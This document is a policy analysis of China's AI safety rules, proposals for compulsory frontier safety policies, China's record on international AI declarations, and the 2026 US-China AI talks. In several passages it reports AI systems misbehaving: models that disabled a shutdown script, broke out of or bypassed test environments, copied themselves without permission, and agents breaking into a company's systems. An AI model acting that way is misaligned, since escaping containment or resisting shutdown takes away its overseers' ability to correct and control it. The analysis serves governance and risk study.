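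The ethics measures apply earlier in a model's development. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions told universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A committee could, in principle, object to a dangerous training run before it began. But its members work for the organisation that wants to train the model, and would need a good reason to stop a project their employer's business depended on.

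### The emergency plan and the agent guidelines

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI *anquan* incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that call for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The researchers define these as events on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

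The list is weaker evidence than it looks because it also includes network data security, and an AI *anquan* incident could as easily be a leak of personal data as a rogue model. The plan does show that the central leadership expects AI emergencies of some kind, and it gives officials a reason to prepare for them.

TC260 added some detail that September in a practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also recommends automatic real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs. The guide is voluntary and, according to AI Safety in China, does not explicitly address frontier risks.

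The 15th Five-Year Plan also calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the only risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The plan encourages research into more powerful systems by calling for "exploring pathways" to general AI, but it does not name the dangers particular to those systems.

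The guidelines of 8 May 2026 on AI agents are more specific. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued them as "implementation opinions", the same kind of document as the State Council's instructions on AI Plus. The guidelines divide an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over what it does. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

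Oversight depends on where people use the agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and product recalls. Agents for office work and entertainment are subject only to self-assessment, information reporting, and supervision by platforms and industry bodies. An agent that approves loans would therefore face stricter checks than one that books meeting rooms, even if the same model ran both.

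The guidelines address loss of control, but in softer terms than some reports suggest. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the translation, this is one aim in a paragraph about building better software tools, with no deadline or penalty. Much of the security section lists things to "research", "explore" or "improve".

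In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official explaining the purpose of the guidelines mentioned agents behaving out of control, privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. But the official also called the guidelines a concrete measure for carrying out AI Plus, and repeated the AI Plus target of more than 70% uptake by 2027. The agencies want to make agents safe enough for most of the economy to use.

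Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think stories of agents causing catastrophes are overstated. They argue that people can always limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down. These limits would work against most faulty agents, but they are reliable only if the agent can't get around them, and TC260's own cases include models that disabled a shutdown script and broke out of a test environment.

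### How frontier safety policies could fit Chinese law

A frontier safety policy is a company's written commitment to take particular precautions if a model has a particular dangerous ability. It specifies in advance the abilities, the tests for them, and the response if a model crosses a threshold. People who disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely can still agree on such a policy, because the burdensome precautions apply only if the tests find a dangerous ability.

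Zhang and colleagues propose making these policies compulsory in China. They fit them into the four phases that the country's Emergency Response Law already uses for floods, accidents and epidemics. Suppose a company's policy names one dangerous ability, a model copying itself to another computer without help:

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Before training, the company commits itself to isolating any model with this ability and withholding it from release. It also agrees with regulators on how to contact each other in an emergency.
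2. **Monitoring and early warning.** The company tests for the ability at set intervals, while data centres watch for signs of unauthorised copies.
3. **Response and rescue.** If a model does copy itself, the company cuts off access and reports the incident, and data centres suspend the hardware the copies are using.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Investigators work out what went wrong without looking for someone to punish, and the company revises its policy and rehearses the next emergency.

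The policy has most of its effect in the first two phases. The paper also finds the main gap in Chinese rules there. The rules require assessments before release and reports of incidents, but they have few ways to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development. Writing rules to fill this gap would be easy. The CAC could add a frontier safety policy to the documents companies must already prepare, and add tests for dangerous abilities to the assessment for the 31 risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a set of such tests that regulators could adopt.

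Other governments have started to require something similar. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours. New York's version takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The European Union has a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet binding obligations under its AI Act. Chinese officials therefore could not say that such a requirement would impose on Chinese companies a burden that no foreign rival faces.

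The proposal has weaknesses, some of which the authors acknowledge. Companies can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and a badly designed test may miss even those. A check just before public release may also be too late if the model can escape from the laboratory. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its safety depends almost entirely on the first two phases.

Voluntary policies may not last either. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put the requirement into law.

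### The long wait for an AI law

China could create such a duty in a general AI law, which it has been preparing for years. The State Council indicated in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 that a law was being drafted. Scholars have also written their own versions. A model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require providers to assess their models' risks before and during use and to set up a system for managing those risks. AI Safety in China reported in early 2026 that leading legal scholars had also included extreme risks in their proposals.

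The legislature has been less eager. In March 2026 its chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation but said the legislature planned to formulate laws on finance and transnational corruption that year, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China found the wording on AI substantively identical to that of 2025, except that AI now had its own sentence. It concluded that a comprehensive law was not imminent and that the government would probably keep adding AI clauses to existing laws.

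Ministers and planners have sounded more urgent. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research and legislation on AI. In May the State Council said in the preface to its annual legislative plan that it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. But the official English summary of that year's legislative agenda (gov.cn, 2026) names no AI law.

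On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, Caixin reported. Wang said it would form the main structure of China's AI legislation, with further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. If that includes training and internal testing, the standards could cover a stage that the present registration system mostly misses.

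This was at least the fourth official promise of faster AI legislation in 2026, and the NDRC gave no date for a draft. The power to pass laws belongs to the legislature, not the NDRC, and the legislature had committed only to research.

Local governments may adopt binding rules before the central government does. The state-run weekly *Outlook* (2026) described local AI legislation as a way to explore options for more forward-looking national rules on AI *anquan*. China often tests policies locally before adopting them nationwide. But cities also compete for AI companies, so they are unlikely to want the country's strictest rules on frontier training.

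### What the companies do

Chinese companies have promised more than the law requires. The 17 that signed a December 2024 pledge agreed to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by having people attack them to find weaknesses. An updated version in July 2025 asked for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Five new companies signed it, but DeepSeek was among those that did not, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

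Companies have been slower to publish evidence that they keep such promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai joined 17 others in agreeing to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, none of the three had done so, Zhang and colleagues report. Five of the other 17 signatories had also failed to publish one. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Another study, of more than 40 policy documents, found that American laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically.

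DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks without publishing the results. Outsiders can't tell how demanding those tests were, or whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the best Chinese safety framework, as an example for developers to follow. It covers dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" calls for more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework is much closer to a frontier safety policy than anything the government requires, but no company has to adopt it.

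State institutes also test commercial models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code. CAICT left most of the reported results anonymous, so customers couldn't avoid the riskiest models and the developers suffered little embarrassment.

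More such results are coming. Another large state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its tests, and in July 2026 Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform and announced that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. A company with a frontier safety policy would have to respond to a result like that, but the Chinese rules described here would not require a developer to.

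*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that two leading figures in Chinese AI addressed these risks in 2026. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

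Xu's remark helps explain why companies have done so little, since few would pay for protection against a danger they believe only their competitors face. But Chinese companies face it too. The Straits Times reported that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute. Xu's approach also leaves little time to prepare, because a company that waits until it feels the risk will already need a safety policy when it starts writing one. Liang's warning is more useful to engineers, although a company can publish such a warning without promising to delay anything.

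### Weak will, or guidance first?

One explanation for the gap between the official warnings and the binding rules is that the government doesn't want to restrain its developers over catastrophic risk. It can act quickly on other AI problems. When OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over concerns about data security. They have also banned AI partners for minors. So the government could also require a handful of leading laboratories to test for dangerous abilities.

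The other explanation is that Chinese regulators begin with guidance and make it binding once they know what works. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC has not rushed to issue more binding law since its rules on generative AI, and instead maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary on the second framework notes that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China and elsewhere. That is a good reason to wait, because a compulsory test that unsafe models could easily pass would give regulators false confidence.

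Content labelling is a good test of the second explanation because guidance on it became law. TC260 published a practice guide on labelling AI-generated content in August 2023. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued binding measures, backed by a mandatory national standard. Both took effect that September, about two years after the guide was published.

Two years after its first warning about loss of control, TC260 published another voluntary framework. Labelling is only one case, so it can't establish a normal timetable, and measuring whether a model might escape is much harder than checking for a label. Rules in force since January 2023 also already required labels on some AI-generated content, so TC260's labelling guide explained how to fulfil a duty that companies already had. Companies have no comparable duty on catastrophic risk for TC260 to build on.

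The standard with the 31 risks is a less encouraging precedent. In an early version from February 2024, TC260 told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and mentioned models that could copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. The document became a national standard in 2025, but Zhang and colleagues mention none of these dangers when they describe its 31 risks. The guidance gained authority, but the tests that came with it covered content and rights.

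The drafters may have left severe risks out of the tests because nobody had a reliable way to measure them. That reason is weaker now that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own tests for these risks and other governments require plans for them. Regulators could also start by requiring developers to run such tests and report the results privately, without setting a pass mark.

On this evidence, the government's priorities explain the gap better than any lack of power does. The labelling case shows that guidance can become law within a few years, so the gap could still close. The first draft of the AI law will be a better guide to whether it will than another framework, especially if the draft specifies whether developers must test for catastrophic risk before release and who can stop the release if a model fails.

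## What China has signed on AI risk, and what it has declined

China has signed several international statements on AI risk, including one that warns of catastrophe. None is legally binding, and none would delay a Chinese model. The statements it declined to sign better show the limits of what it will agree to, because some of them addressed the same dangers in similar words.

### Bletchley and Seoul

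In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, hosted by Britain. The United States, 26 other countries and the European Union also signed. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not, and listed "unintended issues of control" among the causes. China's TC260 published its own warning about control ten months later.

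The signatories also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and "address the development gap". They favoured proportionate regulation that supports innovation. They asked companies for more openness and better safety tests, but required neither. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI, a principle from the initiative Xi had announced two weeks earlier.

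South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration after a session that did not include China. Chinese officials joined the ministers' session the next day. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, but China did not.

The ministers had gone further than Bletchley in two ways. They described loss of control concretely, as models evading oversight by bypassing safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. They also agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions.

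The first of these is unlikely to have deterred Beijing, since TC260 warned that September about AI that copies itself and seeks power. The statement also addressed development, with innovation and inclusion as two of its three themes. The thresholds are a more likely obstacle. A government that helps to set a threshold will have to explain itself when one of its own companies crosses it, and China's official warnings still contain no such thresholds.

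### Soldiers, AI and nuclear weapons

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea organised a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI. China and the United States both backed its mild call to action. Supporters agreed that people must remain responsible for what military AI does. They also accepted that an army could fall behind by adopting AI too slowly, or cause accidental harm by adopting it too soon. At the same summit the United States presented its own political declaration on the military use of AI. Dozens of countries have since endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

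A second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. About 60 countries supported it, but China declined to. The Blueprint called for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons.

Two months later, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting.

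The Lima wording is narrower than the Blueprint's. Suppose an AI system classifies a radar signal as an incoming missile, and a president relies on that to order a launch. This would satisfy the Lima commitment, because a human made the decision. Under the Blueprint, people would also have to control the radar analysis, because it informed the decision. China could accept the Lima commitment without telling anyone how its early-warning systems work. Neither text provides for inspectors, but the Blueprint's wording invites questions about those systems.

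At a third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a text about testing, risk assessment and clear chains of command. China refused, and so did the United States, which had supported the two earlier texts. China's reluctance was therefore no longer unusual among the strongest military powers.

### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

The later civilian texts are easier to sign. France's February 2025 summit ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its first priority was to make AI more accessible and reduce digital divides. China signed it along with about 60 others, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text dealt too little with national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

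India's February 2026 summit focused on access, skills, economic growth and shared resources. China, the United States and more than 80 other countries endorsed its declaration, whose commitments were voluntary.

France and India changed the agenda of the summits they hosted and left catastrophic harm and loss of control out of the final texts. The countries that had signed the Seoul ministerial statement mostly went along with them. China's signatures in Paris and New Delhi are therefore not evidence that it avoids the subject or that it accepts it.

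In August 2025, China joined a consensus in the UN General Assembly to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel's 40 experts, two of them Chinese, assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but may not prescribe policy. Under the resolution, neither body may deal with military matters. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

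| Text | Catastrophe or loss of control | Development and access | Limits on anyone | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | No | Accepts military use | None | Signed |
| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | Accepts military use | Voluntary practices for armed forces | Did not sign |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Both | Yes | None | Signed |
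| Ministerial statement, Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks, including evading human oversight | Yes | None yet, but thresholds to follow | Attended, did not sign |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Some help with skills | Voluntary, but covers steps leading to nuclear use | Did not sign |
| Biden–Xi understanding, Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Not in the nuclear commitment | A person takes the final decision | Agreed |
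| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Main subject | None | Signed |
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Not named, though risks are in the panel's remit | Yes | None, and military uses excluded | Joined the consensus |
| Military AI text, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | Accepts military use | Voluntary testing and oversight | Did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | Main subject | None | Signed |

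Four of these texts name a catastrophic danger. China accepted Bletchley but declined the Seoul ministerial statement, and accepted the Lima understanding but declined the Blueprint. In each pair, it accepted the general principle and refused the version that would have led to more detailed questions, about its companies' models in the first pair and its nuclear command in the second. Four cases are a small sample and the pattern may not be deliberate, but it matches the domestic warnings.

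### The talks of 2026

The Biden administration held one meeting with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Talks resumed after Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, during which he and Xi agreed to start a government-level dialogue. The Fudan University commentary *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the visit with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

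Each side suspected the other's motives. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought safety talks would give Washington a useful view of Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected more restrictions to follow.

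The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong confirmed in one sentence that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, then returned to trade. The arrangement brought AI risk to officials who usually work on tariffs. Discussing it alongside China's grievance about chips could make a bargain easier, or it could let a dispute over exports delay the safety talks.

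On 24 September, the day of the White House summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Trump may still have been partly right about Beijing's position, because Xi was repeating a principle he had already stated in Shanghai, and it would not have required either country to change what its laboratories were doing.

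Two days later the governments published their lists of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The ministry recorded an "AI Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI", with another meeting in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The White House's wording was almost identical, except that it replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use that name. The Chinese ministry recorded no such agreement and wrote "AI" throughout. The point is trivial, but it shows that the White House could announce as settled something that China's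 official list left out.

Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing when agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The same question applies to Beijing for Kimi K3, which got past the limits of a British test environment in August. An alert channel is most useful if both governments settle such cases beforehand, because the government of the country where an accident starts will be tempted to keep quiet.

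China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the purpose more narrowly. He said the two leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, so the phrase does not cover an AI that escapes its developers' control, although that would plainly be an "incident".

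### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's binding rules do not require tests for catastrophic risk, so even an exchange of methods could be valuable.

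Six days later, and three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Chinese commentators had predicted a move like this.

Xi and Trump met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes one sentence on AI in its account of Xi's remarks. He said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua did not say the two leaders had agreed to this, though a few paragraphs earlier it used the word "agreed" for a plan to develop the overall relationship. Its account of Trump's remarks lists "super intelligence", after farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

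The American version was much bolder. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". These positions are compatible if the guardrails apply only to the two countries or are not binding. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an early report, described them more modestly as "minimum guardrails". Trump did not define "superintelligence".

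| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, September | "AI Dialogue" | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Alerts, September | "Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
| Name of the technology, September | Nothing | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" |
| Safety limits, November | Countries "should" coordinate and keep AI under human control | "Joint guardrails" |
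| Military decisions, November | Nothing | Humans "should always be involved" |

Only Bessent gave concrete details of what the leaders had agreed. On 20 November he told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he gave a third version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes all three.

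The three versions would have very different effects. If a general sends out 500 drones that then choose their own targets, the first version forbids the attack unless a person is also involved in each choice of target. Under the second, it depends on whether a drone strike counts as a "major" action. The third permits it, because a human launched the operation. A treaty would have to choose one version, but a minister speaking on television can leave the choice open.

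Any of the three would go beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. The first would also commit China to more than the military texts it had turned down. If Xi agreed to it, it was China's most important concession on AI so far. Xinhua did not report it, whereas China itself published the nuclear understanding in 2024. Most likely, the leaders discussed the principle and Bessent remembered it as firmer than it was. Or Xi may have agreed privately and not wanted his own armed forces to learn of it from the news. Other governments would be unwise to rely on the commitment until a Chinese official confirms it.

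### Does protecting development bring China to sign?

A common reading of this record is that China will acknowledge severe risk when a text also protects development and comes from a forum China regards as fair. The Bletchley summit fits this reading well because Britain invited China despite objections from some British politicians, and the declaration addressed both catastrophic risk and the needs of developing countries.

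The rest of the record supports the claim less than it seems to. The Paris, New Delhi and UN texts met both conditions but did not mention severe risk, so they can't show what China would have done if they had. The Seoul ministerial statement did mention it and also protected development, yet China declined to sign. In Lima, China accepted a limit on AI with no promise about development, even though the other government was restricting its access to chips. Language about development is therefore neither enough to win China's agreement nor always necessary. It probably only makes a text easier to defend in Beijing. China has also combined warnings with support for development in its own texts, such as Xi's Shanghai speech, but these don't show what would persuade it to sign a text negotiated with other governments.

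China's exclusion from the leaders' session in Seoul better explains why it did not sign there. Chinese officials may not have wanted to complete a process whose main session had left them out. Yet China signed the declaration at Bletchley, where Britain also held part of the summit with only like-minded countries. The order may matter, because the Bletchley declaration came before the session that excluded China.

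The host country is a poor guide to whether China will sign. China signed in Britain and the Netherlands but refused in South Korea, though all three are American allies and South Korea had helped organise the Dutch summit. Relations with a host can change, however. Between the two military summits, the Netherlands extended its restrictions on sales of chipmaking machines to China, which could have made Beijing less willing to endorse a text with Dutch backing.

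Military secrecy explains why China declined to endorse the Blueprint and the A Coruña declaration, and why the Lima understanding is carefully limited to the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States also refused to sign in A Coruña, which suggests that great powers in general dislike discussing how their militaries use AI. Secrecy doesn't explain why China declined the Seoul ministerial statement, which was about civilian models, unless Beijing already saw its best models as strategic assets. Some former American officials hoped that safety talks would expose China's weaknesses, which gives Beijing some reason to see its models that way.

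The United States has been more reluctant than China in some forums. It refused the Paris statement and voted against the UN panel's members, both of which China supported. But China has never accepted a text that would let others judge when one of its models is too dangerous.

The two governments could now test that. Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by Caixin five days after the Shenzhen meeting, proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The discussion could begin with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. It would become harder for both governments when it turned to what happens to a model that fails the tests.
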